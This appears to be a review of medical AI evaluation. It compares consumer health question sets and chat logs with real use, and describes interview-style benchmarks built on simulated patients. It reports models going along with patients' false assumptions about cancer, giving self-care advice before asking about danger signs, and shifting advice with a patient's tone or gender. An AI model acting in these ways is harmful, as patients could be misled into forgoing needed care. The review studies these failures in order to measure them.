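HealthChat-11K is an imperfect sample of patients. Some conversations are years old, and people may have held back if they knew their messages would go into a public dataset. Some users were probably students or researchers, and some pretended to be clinicians to get around a chatbot's reluctance to give medical advice. Because the dataset was heavily filtered, the share of its conversations on each subject cannot be compared with Copilot's.

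### What the consumer question sets contain

Question sets written to study the public's needs are arguably better suited to that purpose than MedQA's exam questions, but they have gaps too. Rajkomar and colleagues at Apple examined six of them: HealthSearchQA, MedRedQA, HealthBench, a collection of short search-style questions called MashQA, and two sets of prompts built from Fitbit sleep and fitness data. After removing 1,327 questions that seemed to come from health professionals, they had 18,707 left.

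OpenAI's GPT-5.2 labelled each question for things like its purpose, its medical subject, who it concerned and how much background it included. Simple rules were enough for the Fitbit prompts because they follow a fixed format. On HealthBench, a second model from a different company gave the same label about 90% of the time. Two physicians reviewed 80 questions, half of them chosen because the models had disagreed, and found about 97% of GPT-5.2's labels reasonable.

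Only 5.5% of the questions were about managing a chronic disease. Laboratory results appeared in 5.2%, and text copied from a medical record appeared in 0.6%. Malaria came up 39 times and tuberculosis 25 times. Self-harm and suicidal thoughts together accounted for under 0.7%.

Rajkomar and colleagues also object that the sets assume a "standard adult", because 89% of the questions are in that group, against 6.4% about children and 4.6% about people over 65. Older people are even less well represented than this suggests, because 659 of the 861 questions about them are synthetic Fitbit prompts, which leaves 202 in the other four sets. However, the 89% consists of questions that give no sign of the person's age beyond adulthood. "Is blood in phlegm serious?" counts as a question from a standard adult, but a 75-year-old smoker could have typed it. So the label often means that the question omits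 the person's age, as real messages do too.

The Fitbit prompts also distort other figures. The 3,271 prompts, expanded from 857 invented cases, make up over a sixth of the collection. All are single-turn and concern fitness or sleep, and none resembles a message a person would type, since the typical sleep prompt is 659 words long.

For rare emergencies, the number of questions matters more than their share. Suicidal thoughts appear in 73 questions, of which 62 are forum posts from MedRedQA and only nine are in HealthBench, the one set with a substantial number of conversations. A model that fails on 28% of such messages would still have about a 5% chance of handling all nine well (0.72⁹ ≈ 0.05), so a perfect result doesn't rule out failing more than a quarter of the time. Even if suicidal messages are just as rare in real use, a test of how models respond to them needs far more than nine.

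### Office visits as a yardstick

Rajkomar and colleagues judge the balance of topics in the question sets against a national survey of US doctors' office visits. Chronic conditions were the main reason for 39% of visits, about seven times their share of the questions. Prevention accounted for 23% of visits but 2.7% of the questions. Only new symptoms seemed to be in proportion, at about 24% of both visits and questions.

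But people have different reasons for visiting a doctor and for writing to a chatbot. Someone with diabetes goes to the clinic several times a year because the clinic asks them to, and people have to go in person to be vaccinated. They can ask a chatbot how a drug works without an appointment. The team accepts that its comparison is approximate because the settings are not equivalent, and cites the Copilot study, which offers a more direct comparison.

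The table compares the six question sets with the two logs that share a list of intents. All figures are percentages. The last column gives the range across the four countries for four of the categories.

| Purpose | Six question sets | Copilot | Donated ChatGPT conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| General health information | 29.3 | 40.7 | 28.3–48.9 |
| Symptoms and test results | 29.0 | 10.9 | 15.1–17.6 |
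| Conditions, medicines and ongoing care | 14.5 | 8.0 | 12.1–15.7 |
| Fitness and lifestyle | 20.8 | 9.0 | – |
| Emotional wellbeing | no such category | 3.9 | 1.8–17.2 |
| Finding care, insurance and paperwork | 2.1 | 15.6 | – |
| Research and study | 1.1 | 11.6 | – |

The comparison required merging some of these categories. Rajkomar and colleagues count test results (4.8%) separately from symptoms (24.2%), and medicines (9.0%) separately from the management of a condition (5.5%), while each pair is a single category in the logs. The categories still match only loosely. Copilot's category for conditions includes the care of minor injuries at home, and a question about how a medicine works may be counted under general information. The question sets have no category for emotional wellbeing, although 5.4% of their questions are about mental health. The fitness figure comes almost entirely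 from the Fitbit prompts, and without them it would be 4.1%.

Even with these reservations, comparing the question sets with the logs gives different results from comparing them with the survey of office visits. Symptoms seemed to be in proportion when measured against the survey, but their share of the question sets is well over twice their share of Copilot conversations. The shortage of questions about ongoing conditions largely disappears. The clearest gap is in administrative help, which accounts for 15.6% of Copilot conversations and 2.1% of the questions.

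The evidence that the question sets underrepresent laboratory results is also weak. Explanations of laboratory or imaging results made up 12.8% of Copilot's symptom category, or about 1.4% of all its health conversations, though other categories may contain more. In the question sets, 5.2% of questions include laboratory results. *Evaluating the Utility of Personal Health Records in Personalized Health AI* (2026), a Google study, lists test results and clinical documents among the recurring themes in how people use the company's Gemini app, but does not give their frequency. The form of the questions is a better reason to criticize the sets. Almost all of the questions with laboratory results are MedRedQA posts, in which users have already picked out the numbers they think matter, whereas a person using a chatbot can paste in the whole report.

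The question sets also represent questions about other people better than expected. Excluding the Fitbit prompts and questions that aren't about a particular person, about 16% concern a child, parent, partner or someone else, close to Copilot's one in seven.

Even so, the logs are the wrong measure for some purposes. They record what people ask now, and people with several chronic illnesses may be underrepresented among chatbot users. A health service that wants a chatbot to support its diabetes patients should give more weight to the 39% than to Copilot's 8%. A safety test should include far more emergencies than ordinary use does, just as pilots practise engine failures more often than they experience them.

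Rajkomar and colleagues propose that every health benchmark come with a "query profile" describing its medical subjects, the purposes of its questions, how much background they give, how serious the cases are, and whether the questions include data such as laboratory results or scans. The proposal is modelled on CONSORT, a set of guidelines under which reports of clinical trials describe who took part. These descriptions let a doctor see, for example, that a drug was tested on nobody over 70, though CONSORT does not require a trial to enrol everyone. The team has released software that produces the profile automatically.

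The proposal would take little work and would have exposed the Fitbit problem immediately, but it would not repair any of the gaps. The automatic labels also need checking: an early version of the rules labelled all 1,750 Fitbit fitness prompts as concerning obesity, and the team had to discard those labels. A profile also describes only the questions, so two benchmarks could have identical profiles even if one rewarded a model for asking about missing facts and the other penalised it for not answering.

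### Conversations that end after one reply

Most questions in the six consumer sets are single-turn, a common complaint about medical benchmarks, but many real conversations are single-turn too. In HealthChat-11K, 55% of conversations consist of one message and one reply, 18% have two turns, 9% have three, and 18% have four or more.

The share of single-turn conversations was higher still, at 81.5%, in a large public hospital in Sichuan, China. *Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial there in June 2025 that tested whether a chatbot would change patients' treatment. It led to fewer prescriptions and more tests. Patients who booked online received a link to the chatbot, on average about a day before they saw the doctor. The logs contain 1,192 messages from 956 visits.

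A single reply could not settle most of these questions. Two-thirds of the messages described symptoms and asked about the cause. In one example, which Chen and colleagues translate from Mandarin, a patient reports about a week of chest tightness and slight pain when breathing deeply. The patient does not give an age or mention fever, a cough, a swollen leg or a recent journey, any of which might change how urgently they need to be seen.

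The hospital's patients were unusual in that they already had an appointment, so they had less reason to press the chatbot for a complete answer. Patients used the chatbot before only 17.1% of the visits for which it was available to them, and those who used it were more often young, male and employed. The trial also left out children and the roughly one-third of outpatients who did not book online.

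*Evaluating Large Language Models' Responses to Sexual and Reproductive Health Queries* (2026) reports longer conversations with a chatbot in Nepal, averaging about five user messages each (27,689 messages in 5,635 conversations). Many of the messages were trivial, such as "thank you", and the researchers had already excluded conversations that consisted only of a greeting. Still, people may be more willing to keep talking about a subject they find hard to raise with anyone else.

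How common single-turn use appears also depends on whether one counts conversations or messages. If 55% of the 11,000 conversations in HealthChat-11K have a single message, those conversations contain about 6,000 of the 25,000 messages, and the remaining three-quarters or so belong to longer conversations. At the Chinese hospital, about 65% of messages were the only one in their conversation. The share of messages is more useful to a developer who wants to know how often a model must deal with earlier messages, and the share of conversations is more useful for estimating how many users will see a second reply.

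Being single-turn does not by itself make a benchmark unrealistic. Nearly all the multi-turn questions in the six sets come from HealthBench, yet 59.4% of its consumer questions are single-turn, close to the share in HealthChat-11K. The median length of these consumer questions, 16 words, is also close to that of real messages. Removing every single-turn question from a benchmark would make it less like ordinary use.

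The more serious fault is that exam questions supply all the relevant facts, while the message about a tight chest does not. Sets of consumer questions vary in how much background they give. Rajkomar and colleagues found that 87.8% of MedRedQA posts give a lot, while 86% of HealthBench's consumer questions give little. HealthSearchQA questions give almost none, but most are general questions about a topic.

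It would help to know how many questions cannot be answered safely without more information. Rajkomar and colleagues labeled whether each question needs clarification, but this label was among the least reliable. The two models agreed on it for 92.8% of HealthBench questions, mostly because they gave nearly every question the same label. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.17, compared with 0.99 for the language label. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

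If the first reply may be the only one a person reads, it has to be useful even though facts are missing. If the reply to the patient with the tight chest named only the most likely cause, perhaps a strained muscle, a blood clot in the lung could go untreated. A reply that only asked three questions would also be risky, because four in five patients would leave without any advice if they behaved as they did at the hospital. A better reply would list the signs that mean the patient should go to hospital now, give provisional advice for when none is present, and ask for the one or two facts most likely to change that advice.

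A single-turn test can measure how well a model responds to incomplete messages if its prompts omit the details that people leave out and its rubric gives credit for mentioning warning signs and asking well-chosen questions, as well as for a correct diagnosis. It still wouldn't measure how the model uses the patient's answer, so the long conversations in the logs need separate tests.

### Why people stop

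These figures don't show that patients want only short conversations, because the chatbots may have given them no reason to reply. A long, polished answer that ends with advice to see a doctor reads like the end of a conversation, whereas a question invites a reply. If the chatbots had asked more questions, fewer conversations might have ended after a single turn.

*Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence for this explanation. The Google team first interviewed 33 people while they discussed their own health questions with experimental chatbots. Participants valued being asked for details, even when one version asked at least four questions before answering. The team then built a "Wayfinding AI" that asks for relevant background, and compared it with ordinary Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each of 130 people discussed a health question of their own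 with both, in random order and without knowing which was which. They preferred the Wayfinding AI for its helpfulness, the relevance of its questions and how well it fitted their situation.

Sayres and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which people thought they were talking to a chatbot but were talking to dermatologists. These participants sent more messages and answered more questions than people who talked to a language model. This suggests that users will continue the conversation if a chatbot behaves like a doctor taking a history.

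These studies don't show how many people would do so at home. The 130 participants had agreed to take part and had instructions to spend at least three minutes with each chatbot. The Wayfinding AI also had a different layout, with its best answer so far in a separate column beside its questions, so its design may partly explain why people preferred it. That layout suits someone who might leave early, because it gives provisional advice before they supply the missing facts.

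People also stop for more ordinary reasons. Someone who asked whether two medicines are safe together may have got a clear answer. Others may have found the reply useless, gone to a search engine or fallen asleep. The logs record that a conversation ended but not why, and Costa-Gomes and colleagues could not see whether anyone went on to get medical care.

Some people may also have continued in a new conversation, which the logs would count separately. Many chatbots can now draw on what a user wrote in earlier conversations, which may include details about their health. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) examined 179,057 ChatGPT conversations and classified about 21% as containing explicit personal health information, including diets, exercise logs and sleep records. In the donated histories studied by Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, health was the subject of only 5% to 12% of conversations,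 depending on the country. The two samples differ, but the gap suggests that people reveal a lot about their health while asking about something else. Someone might mention a pregnancy while planning a holiday and then, a month later, ask in a single message what to take for a urine infection. A chatbot with access to the earlier conversation could avoid recommending doxycycline, but a benchmark that presents only the second message cannot test whether the chatbot would use that information.

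## Experiments that withhold part of the case

Researchers have taken exam questions from sets such as MedQA, hidden most of the facts, and counted how often a model still gets the answer right. They use exam questions because these come with an answer key, while usage logs rarely show what the right advice would have been. The key stays the same when they hide facts, so they can compare a model's score on the complete question with its score when it has to ask for the details.

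### How an exam question becomes an interview

Two projects developed the method at around the same time. Li, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *MEDIQ*, converted MedQA and 140 skin cases into interviews. Johri, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models*, built a similar test called CRAFT-MD from 2,000 vignettes, 1,800 of them from MedQA. The MEDIQ version works like this:

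1. Software separates the patient's age, sex and main complaint from the rest of the description, and a language model breaks the rest into single facts.
2. The model under test receives only the age, sex and main complaint, plus the exam question and its four options.
3. At each turn, the model either chooses an option or asks one short question.
4. A simulated patient answers. This is a second language model that plays the patient from a script (in some studies an actor does this). It picks at most two facts from the list that answer the question, or replies that it cannot answer.
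5. Once the model chooses an option, a program checks the letter against the answer key and counts the questions asked.

In one of the paper's examples, a 40-year-old woman has had difficulty falling asleep, a poor appetite and tiredness for six weeks. The model must choose the best treatment from diazepam, paroxetine, zolpidem and trazodone. An exam candidate would read ten more facts. The woman goes to bed early but lies awake, and she wakes early. She feels irritable and hopeless, has lost interest in her work, has lost 4 kg in a few weeks, and drinks a glass of wine every night instead of eating dinner. She is not anxious in bed, has no thoughts of suicide, has no significant past illnesses and takes no medicines.

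In the sample exchange, the model asks what time the patient usually goes to bed. The simulated patient answers with the first fact on its list, that she goes to bed early but cannot fall asleep, which adds almost nothing to the opening description. A question about her mood would have revealed her hopelessness, which suggests depression and counts against the two sedatives, diazepam and zolpidem. A question about alcohol would have given another reason to avoid them. But the scoring covers only the final answer choice and the number of questions, so a model that chose the right drug after asking about bedtime would get full credit.

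The simulated patient must also be reliable; otherwise, a model may fail only because it received a false answer. Li and colleagues first gave GPT-3.5 the patient description and had it answer freely. In one case, it reported starting insulin the week before, although the patient took no medicines according to the record. On average, only 55.9% of the statements in the simulated patient's answers agreed with the record. Making it choose from a numbered list of facts raised this to 89.1%, but the replies were then in the third person and in the examiner's tidy wording.

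Later simulated patients sound more natural. Johri and colleagues instructed theirs to use everyday language, and dermatologists who read 180 of the conversations found technical terms in about 7% of them, whereas all of the original vignettes contained such terms. For MTDiag, a dataset of diagnostic conversations, Chouayfati and colleagues used a model trained on messages that people had sent to ChatGPT. This model writes vague, colloquial replies in advance, and another model chooses among them during the conversation. But a simulated patient keeps answering as long as the model keeps asking questions, while many real users leave after one reply. Only trials with people can show whether the scores apply to real users.

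### Early results

Llama-3-70B answered 84.7% of the MedQA questions correctly when given the full case description and 58.5% when given only the opening facts. When Li and colleagues allowed it to ask questions, its accuracy fell to 55.1%. Averaged over the models and the two sets of cases, allowing questions lowered accuracy by about 11% relative to answering straight away, though in most cases the models didn't ask any.

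When the models did ask questions, they often repeated themselves or asked about things that were not in the record. Li and colleagues removed the repeated questions from GPT-3.5's conversations and rewrote what remained as a paragraph. Accuracy rose by 5.7 percentage points, to slightly above GPT-3.5's accuracy when it asked no questions. GPT-3.5 had therefore obtained some useful facts but used them poorly when they were scattered through a conversation.

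The team got better results by making the model rate its confidence, explain the rating, and keep asking questions until the rating was high enough. For GPT-3.5, this closed roughly half the accuracy gap between having only the opening facts and having the full description. Llama-3-70B reached only 60.9%, recovering 2.4 of the 26.2 points it had lost. *Decide, Ask, or Defer (2026)* also lets a model defer the case when it has too little evidence.

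CRAFT-MD found questioning somewhat more effective. GPT-4 scored 82.0% on the full vignettes, 52.0% with only the patient's first description of the symptoms, and 62.7% after a conversation, so its questions recovered about a third of the 30 points it had lost. In the sample that the dermatologists read, GPT-4 gathered the complete relevant history in 71% of its conversations, far more often than the other three models. Mistral-v2-7b, however, did slightly worse after a conversation than with the first description alone.

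Researchers have also hidden facts without adding a conversation. *MedClarify* (2026) removed one category of information at a time, such as symptoms, past illnesses or laboratory results, from cases in MedQA and two other sources. Diagnostic accuracy fell there too, so some of the loss in these tests comes from missing facts rather than from how models handle conversation.

### Fifteen models and a fixed record

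The early experiments used models that are now well out of date. *MedRoundsQA* (Mohamed, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen models, several of them released in 2026, on 1,387 diagnostic cases from MedQA, MedMCQA and the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM). GPT-4o sorted each case into a record with 24 slots, and three resident physicians corrected the records. Every model diagnosed the cases twice, first from the full record and then by starting from a brief note and interviewing a simulated patient for up to 20 turns. Neither version offered answer options, so removing them cannot explain any of the difference between the scores.

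All fifteen models scored lower in the interview than with the full record, by 13 to 39 percentage points. Kimi-K2.5 had the best score in both versions but fell from 72.0% to 41.9%, and GPT-4o fell from 67.5% to 31.6%. Phi-4 had the smallest drop, but this is little evidence of interviewing skill because it scored only 33.2% with the full record and had less room to fall.

A model judge rated about 90% to 99% of the questions as relevant, yet the models uncovered only 10% to 37% of the facts in the records. Uncovering more facts did not guarantee a better diagnosis. HuatuoGPT, a medical model, uncovered the most but scored 35.9%, while Kimi-K2.5 uncovered 14%. For most models, accuracy levelled off after 6 to 12 turns, because the extra questions were relevant but rarely helped to choose between the possible diagnoses.

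Mohamed and colleagues tested whether the interviews were too hard by having three resident physicians question the same simulated patient about 60 difficult cases. The physicians got 48% of the diagnoses right on average, in about 7 turns, compared with 27% in about 12 turns for five of the models. Better questioning was therefore possible, although the physicians also missed more than half of the diagnoses.

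Because each record is fixed, the team could change how a patient talks without changing the illness. Accuracy was about 7 to 8 points lower with the least educated version of the patient than with the most educated. In one example, a patient with heart failure talks about eating too much salt, and the model looks for a stomach problem. When a better-informed version of the same patient mentions rapid weight gain and swelling, the model asks about breathlessness when lying down and gets the diagnosis right. An exam question would describe both patients in the same words, so it would not reveal this difference.

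Mohamed and colleagues read 943 failed consultations by GPT-4o, DeepSeek-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In 30% of them, the model never asked the few questions that reviewers considered decisive. In 40%, it hedged or recommended general tests instead of naming a disease, even when it had enough evidence. Such answers count as failures in a test of diagnosis, but someone at home with heart failure might be better off hearing "you need tests this week" than the name of the wrong disease.

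Chouayfati and colleagues designed MTDiag so that researchers could grade a model's questions as well as its diagnosis. They compare two conversations that both open with a three-week headache. In one, the model asks about scalp tenderness, jaw pain and changes in vision, and correctly identifies giant cell arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries that can cause permanent blindness if untreated. In the other, it asks about stress, screen time, hydration and family history, and diagnoses a tension headache.

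Every symptom in MTDiag has a code from a standard medical vocabulary, so a program can detect that all the questions in the second conversation fitted migraine or tension headache and none fitted arteritis. It can also grade the resulting harm, in this case delayed treatment. The data include 68,346 real emergency patients. The team excluded people who had arrived by ambulance or reported very severe pain, since they would be unlikely to type their symptoms into a chatbot. EviMed, the benchmark introduced in *Strong Reasoning Isn't Enough* (2026), also evaluates how well a model obtains evidence, using one agent to simulate the patient and another to report test results.

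### How a better exam score can lead to a worse result

A model's exam rank may not hold in conversation. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters, on MEDIQ's version of the MedQA test set without letting it ask questions. Its accuracy was 0.58 with only the opening facts and 0.86 with the full description.

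Elicitation means getting facts from the patient by asking for them. Suppose that a model either elicits all the decisive facts in a case, and then does as well as it would on the full exam question, or elicits none of them and does only as well as it would with the opening facts. If q is the share of cases in which it succeeds, then

accuracy = q × full-information accuracy + (1 − q) × limited-information accuracy.

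Take 0.58 as the limited-information accuracy for two models. The first scores 0.95 on the exam but elicits the decisive facts in only 30% of cases:

0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.58 = 0.69.

The second scores 0.86 on the exam and elicits them in 80% of cases:

0.8 × 0.86 + 0.2 × 0.58 = 0.80.

The model that scored 9 points lower on the exam now scores 11 points higher. The other model would have to elicit the decisive facts in about 61% of cases to match it.

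These values of q are invented. The all-or-nothing assumption is a simplification, since a model may obtain two of three important facts. Two models with different exam scores would also probably not do equally well on the opening facts.

The formula also works in reverse, as a rough way to estimate q from published results. GPT-4's scores in CRAFT-MD give

q = (62.7 − 52.0) / (82.0 − 52.0) ≈ 0.36.

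Johri and colleagues also had a language model rewrite each conversation as a short summary of only what the patient had revealed, before GPT-4 chose its answer. Accuracy rose to 66.9%, which gives a q of about 0.50. GPT-4 had the same facts in both cases, so part of its apparent failure to elicit facts was a failure to use those it already had. The formula doesn't work for Llama-3-70B in MEDIQ's simplest set-up, where q is negative because the conversation made the model's answers worse.

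The ranking of real models can change in the same way. *Hx2Dx* (Ravenda, Cesarini and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 1,000 NEJM cases. Each model started with one sentence giving the patient's age, sex and complaint. It could then question a simulated patient and request examinations or tests for up to 50 turns before making a diagnosis. For comparison, each model also diagnosed every case with all the evidence provided. The last column of the table shows the results when every model made its own diagnosis from the questions and answers in GLM 5.3 Flash's interviews. All figures are percentages of cases with a correct or partly correct diagnosis.

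| Model | Full case | Own interview | GLM 5.3 Flash's interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 83.9 | 47.4 | 56.3 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 79.7 | 54.4 | 54.4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.1 | 50.3 | 54.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 74.7 | 38.5 | 52.2 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 57.9 | 23.6 | 48.0 |
| Ministral 8B | 56.1 | 21.9 | 45.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1 | 25.7 | 44.9 |

GPT-6 Luna ranked first when given the full case but third when it had to ask for the information. It did about as well as GLM 5.3 Flash when both worked from the same interview, so its weakness was in gathering evidence. Weaker models benefited even more from using interviews they had not conducted themselves. Llama 4 Scout's accuracy doubled, and the gap between the best and worst models shrank from 32.5 points to 11.4.

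Even with GLM 5.3 Flash's better questioning, GPT-6 Luna scored 27.6 points lower than it did on the full case. A chatbot used at home could not obtain some of the missing evidence, because the full cases included scans and tissue samples, which may point directly to the diagnosis. NEJM cases also tend to be unusual or complex, so the losses could differ for everyday complaints. Ravenda and colleagues did not include the larger reasoning models, which may ask better questions.

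### Right answers from too few facts

Qwen scored a surprisingly high 0.58 when given only the opening facts (an age, a sex and a complaint) and the question with its options. Random guessing would give 0.25. Qwen chose the correct option in at least two of four attempts on 61% of the questions, so its right answers were not mostly luck.

Sometimes the opening facts are enough to answer the question. Age, sex and a typical complaint can make one diagnosis much more likely than the other three, and doctors use such probabilities too. Some exam questions also depend little on the particular patient. Li and colleagues found that Llama-3-70B chose the right option 46.3% of the time when given only the final question and the four options, compared with 58.5% when it also had the opening facts. Much of the 58.5% therefore did not depend on knowing anything about the patient.

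The answer options probably help the model, which may reject those that seem implausible or favour the treatment that is most often correct. When Johri and colleagues removed the options in CRAFT-MD, GPT-4's accuracy on the patient's first description fell from 52.0% to 13.3%, a much larger relative fall than on the full vignettes.

Memorisation may also contribute to the score of 0.58, since a model could recognise a question from its options alone. The score cannot distinguish memory from educated guessing. Johri and colleagues checked whether GPT-4 could reproduce their vignettes and found no sign that it had trained on them, but their method can miss memorised text. They also wrote 100 skin cases that had never been public. Models again did better on the complete vignettes than in conversation, so memorisation cannot fully explain that gap.

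A model that asks no questions can still be right more than half the time when given only partial facts, which makes it difficult to judge a model's questions by its final answers. Answering without asking is risky for patients because the model may sound just as confident when a missing fact would have changed its answer.

Huang and colleagues propose a separate measure called final sufficiency, which records whether the facts a model has collected are enough to determine the answer, whatever answer it then gives. They also build groups of problems that start with the same information but have different answers, so a model that always favours the most likely answer will fail on the rest of the group.

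The test set contains 5,251 problems from logic, mathematics, biology, medicine and general knowledge. In the logic problems, models nearly always detected that something was missing but underestimated how much. When two facts were missing, their estimates were too low about four times as often as too high. Giving them the true number helped only a little, because they still requested the wrong facts. The medical problems follow decision trees from clinical guidelines and textbooks, in which one answer determines the next useful question. For example, the right examination for pelvic pain depends on whether the pain is acute or chronic. Models that requested facts in the wrong order were less accurate even when they eventually obtained every fact they needed. However, these problems have a definite set of sufficient facts, which a patient's complaint does not always have.

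### When the first message is vague

Many real patient messages are less orderly than an interview that starts with a clear age, sex and complaint. Hua and colleagues wrote four cases that open with short, misspelled or falsely reassuring messages. One begins "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisning". Later, the patient reveals that they have diabetes, use insulin, have skipped a dose and are breathing strangely. These facts suggest diabetic ketoacidosis, a complication of diabetes that needs urgent treatment.

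The team tried to approximate ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude by sending the messages to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each model handled each case twice, once with no special instruction and once with a short instruction to ask the few questions most likely to change its judgment of urgency before giving advice, correct unsafe plans, recommend a suitable level of care, and write a summary the patient could read to a clinician.

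In 9 of 12 conversations without the instruction, the first reply gave self-care advice before the patient had answered any questions, compared with none of the 12 with it. Summaries for a clinician appeared in 10 of 12 conversations with the instruction and in none without it.

The instruction was less successful at getting models to ask the right questions. In the vomiting case, none of the three models first asked about long-term illness or regular medicines without the instruction, and only one did with it. The scripted patient mentioned the diabetes later whether or not the model asked, but a real patient might never have done so. Hua and colleagues therefore reran the vomiting case and a calf pain case with a simulated patient that answered only what the model asked. They conclude that the instruction changed the order of the conversation but did not reliably bring out the decisive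 facts.

Early advice is not necessarily a mistake. Eight of the 12 first replies without the instruction also asked at least three questions that bore on urgency, and a patient who stops reading may need some provisional guidance. The advice becomes dangerous when it supports a harmless explanation that nobody has checked. In the calf-pain case, all three models suggested treatment for a muscle strain before asking anything about the risk of a blood clot. They did better with the chest-pain case, where all three responded to the opening message, "chest hurt", by starting with emergency warning signs, even without the instruction.

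This is a small demonstration that uses four cases written to expose the problem. Each combination of model, case and instruction was run only once, and a second run might have gone differently. The 12 conversations in each condition are repeated tests of the same four stories, so 9 of 12 is not an estimate of how often chatbots give premature advice. The results show that a few sentences of instruction can change what a model does first, and a developer could test this on many more cases at little expense.

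### Scoring the whole case

A patient often needs several correct answers in a row, such as what is wrong, which test to have and how to treat it, but most benchmarks give credit for each answer separately. In *Large Language Model Performance on Multistep Clinical Cases*, Cha, Zhao and Zong (2026) scored models in two ways on 189 cases with 473 questions from the Chinese medical licensing exam. The usual score is the share of questions answered correctly. The stricter score counts a case only if the model answers all of its two to four questions correctly.

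DeepSeek-R1 answered 89.9% of the questions correctly but got every question right in only 79.9% of the cases. For GPT-4o, the figures were 83.5% and 65.6%. Someone who used the per-question score to judge how often a model handles a whole case without a mistake would overestimate it.

Most of the drop in scores comes from requiring several correct answers in a row, so it does not show that the models lost track of a case. If a model answers each question correctly 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get two in a row right 81% of the time and three in a row about 73% of the time. Cha and colleagues calculated the share of cases each model would get fully correct if its errors were independent. The results were 76.6% for DeepSeek-R1 and 64.4% for GPT-4o, slightly below the observed shares.

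They also asked each question in a new conversation, so a model never had to build on its own earlier answer. This design could not detect errors that carry over from one reply to the next, such as a wrong diagnosis that could lead to the wrong test and then the wrong treatment.

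## Experiments that change the wording or the answer format

A patient's message can contain every fact a doctor would need and still be very different from an exam question. The patient may assume something untrue, type in capitals, or expect advice in sentences rather than a lettered choice. To find out how much these differences matter, researchers keep the medical facts the same and change how the patient words the question or how the model has to answer it.

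### Questions that assume something false

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cancer-Myth*, began with 25 questions from the website of CancerCare, a cancer support organisation. Three cancer physicians, who did not know who had written each answer, rated answers from three language models and from the social workers who had replied on the site. GPT-4-Turbo averaged 4.13 out of 5 and the social workers 3.20. But the physicians noticed that the models often answered as if a mistaken belief in the question were true.

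In one example, someone asks what to expect for their 70-year-old mother, who has advanced lymphoma and whose companions have told her that nobody will treat it at this stage. The model describes palliative care, which aims for comfort rather than a cure. Some advanced lymphomas are curable, so this sympathetic answer could lead the family to give up on a treatment that might work.

To test for this fault on a larger scale, the team collected 994 myths about cancer treatment from public websites, such as the belief that everyone with colorectal cancer needs a colostomy bag for life. A language model turned each myth into three patient questions that presupposed it, and then answered them. GPT-4o scored each answer 1 if it corrected the false assumption, 0 if it showed some awareness of the problem but did not fully correct it, and −1 if it missed the problem.

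The team kept the questions whose answers scored −1. They ran the procedure separately with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and got 1,692 questions. They chose 888 of these so that no single type of mistake dominated, and cancer physicians approved 585.

The main measure is the share of answers that score 1. Gemini 1.5 Pro did best with 27.2%, followed by Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 19.8%, GPT-4-Turbo with 15.4% and GPT-4o with 5.8%. GPT-4-Turbo had written the highest-rated answers to the CancerCare questions. MDAgents, a system in which several copies of a model play doctors who confer, had set records on seven medical benchmarks but corrected the patient's premise in only 2.2% of its answers. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the role-play encourages the models to build on the premise without examining it.

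The team had selected questions that a model had already got wrong, so these percentages don't show how often chatbots mislead cancer patients. This selection probably lowered GPT-4o's score the most, since about half of the 1,692 questions were ones it had got wrong. Some of the required corrections are also debatable. In one question, the family of a man with melanoma plans regular skin checks and asks how often he should have them. The expected correction is that melanoma can also develop in places that dermatologists don't usually examine, such as the eye. A reply that only gave the right interval would count as a failure.

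A 2026 version of *Cancer-Myth* tested newer models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, and none corrected more than 43% of the false assumptions in its questions. Adding a warning to the prompt and optimising its wording raised the figure to 80%. The team also wrote 150 questions that physicians confirmed contained no false assumptions. With the warning, models claimed to find one in 41% of these questions.

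These false alarms are a serious drawback if most patients' assumptions are sound. People often propose an answer in their question, as the chat logs show, and many of those proposals are reasonable. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 questions contain a false assumption. At these rates, a model would correct 40 of them and wrongly challenge about 390 of the other 950 patients. Ordinary questions may cause fewer false alarms than these 150 did. Still, a model that contradicted everyone would get the best score on a benchmark made up only of false assumptions.

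### Typing errors, tone and gender

Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, changed features of patients' messages that should not affect the advice. They used 61 computer-written cancer cases, each with a question from the patient, and 147 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask doctors questions. They left out sex-specific conditions.

The team made nine altered versions of each message. It used simple rules to add typos, extra spaces or exclamation marks, or to put the text in all capitals or all lower case. It used a small language model, Llama-3-8B, to swap or remove the patient's gender, make the patient sound unsure, or add dramatic language. Four models then replied to each version, and Llama-3-8B recorded whether each reply recommended managing at home, seeing a clinician, or having a test or some other medical resource.

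Language models can give different advice when they receive the same message twice. The team therefore measured how often the advice changed when they sent the original message again, and subtracted this from the rate for each altered version. The table shows these differences, in percentage points, for advice on managing at home.

| Change to the message | Advice changed | Changed towards managing at home | Wrongly changed towards managing at home |
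|---|---|---|---|
| Dramatic language | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Unsure language | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |

The last column covers only messages for which clinicians had labelled the right advice, so it can exceed the one before it.

Dramatic language had the largest effect. The models more often told patients who used it to stay at home, although a patient who sounds more alarmed might be expected to get more care. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so the average score alone would not reveal the extra cases in which the models told patients who needed care to do without it. After the team added extra spaces, the models also made about 7% more errors for female patients than for male ones.

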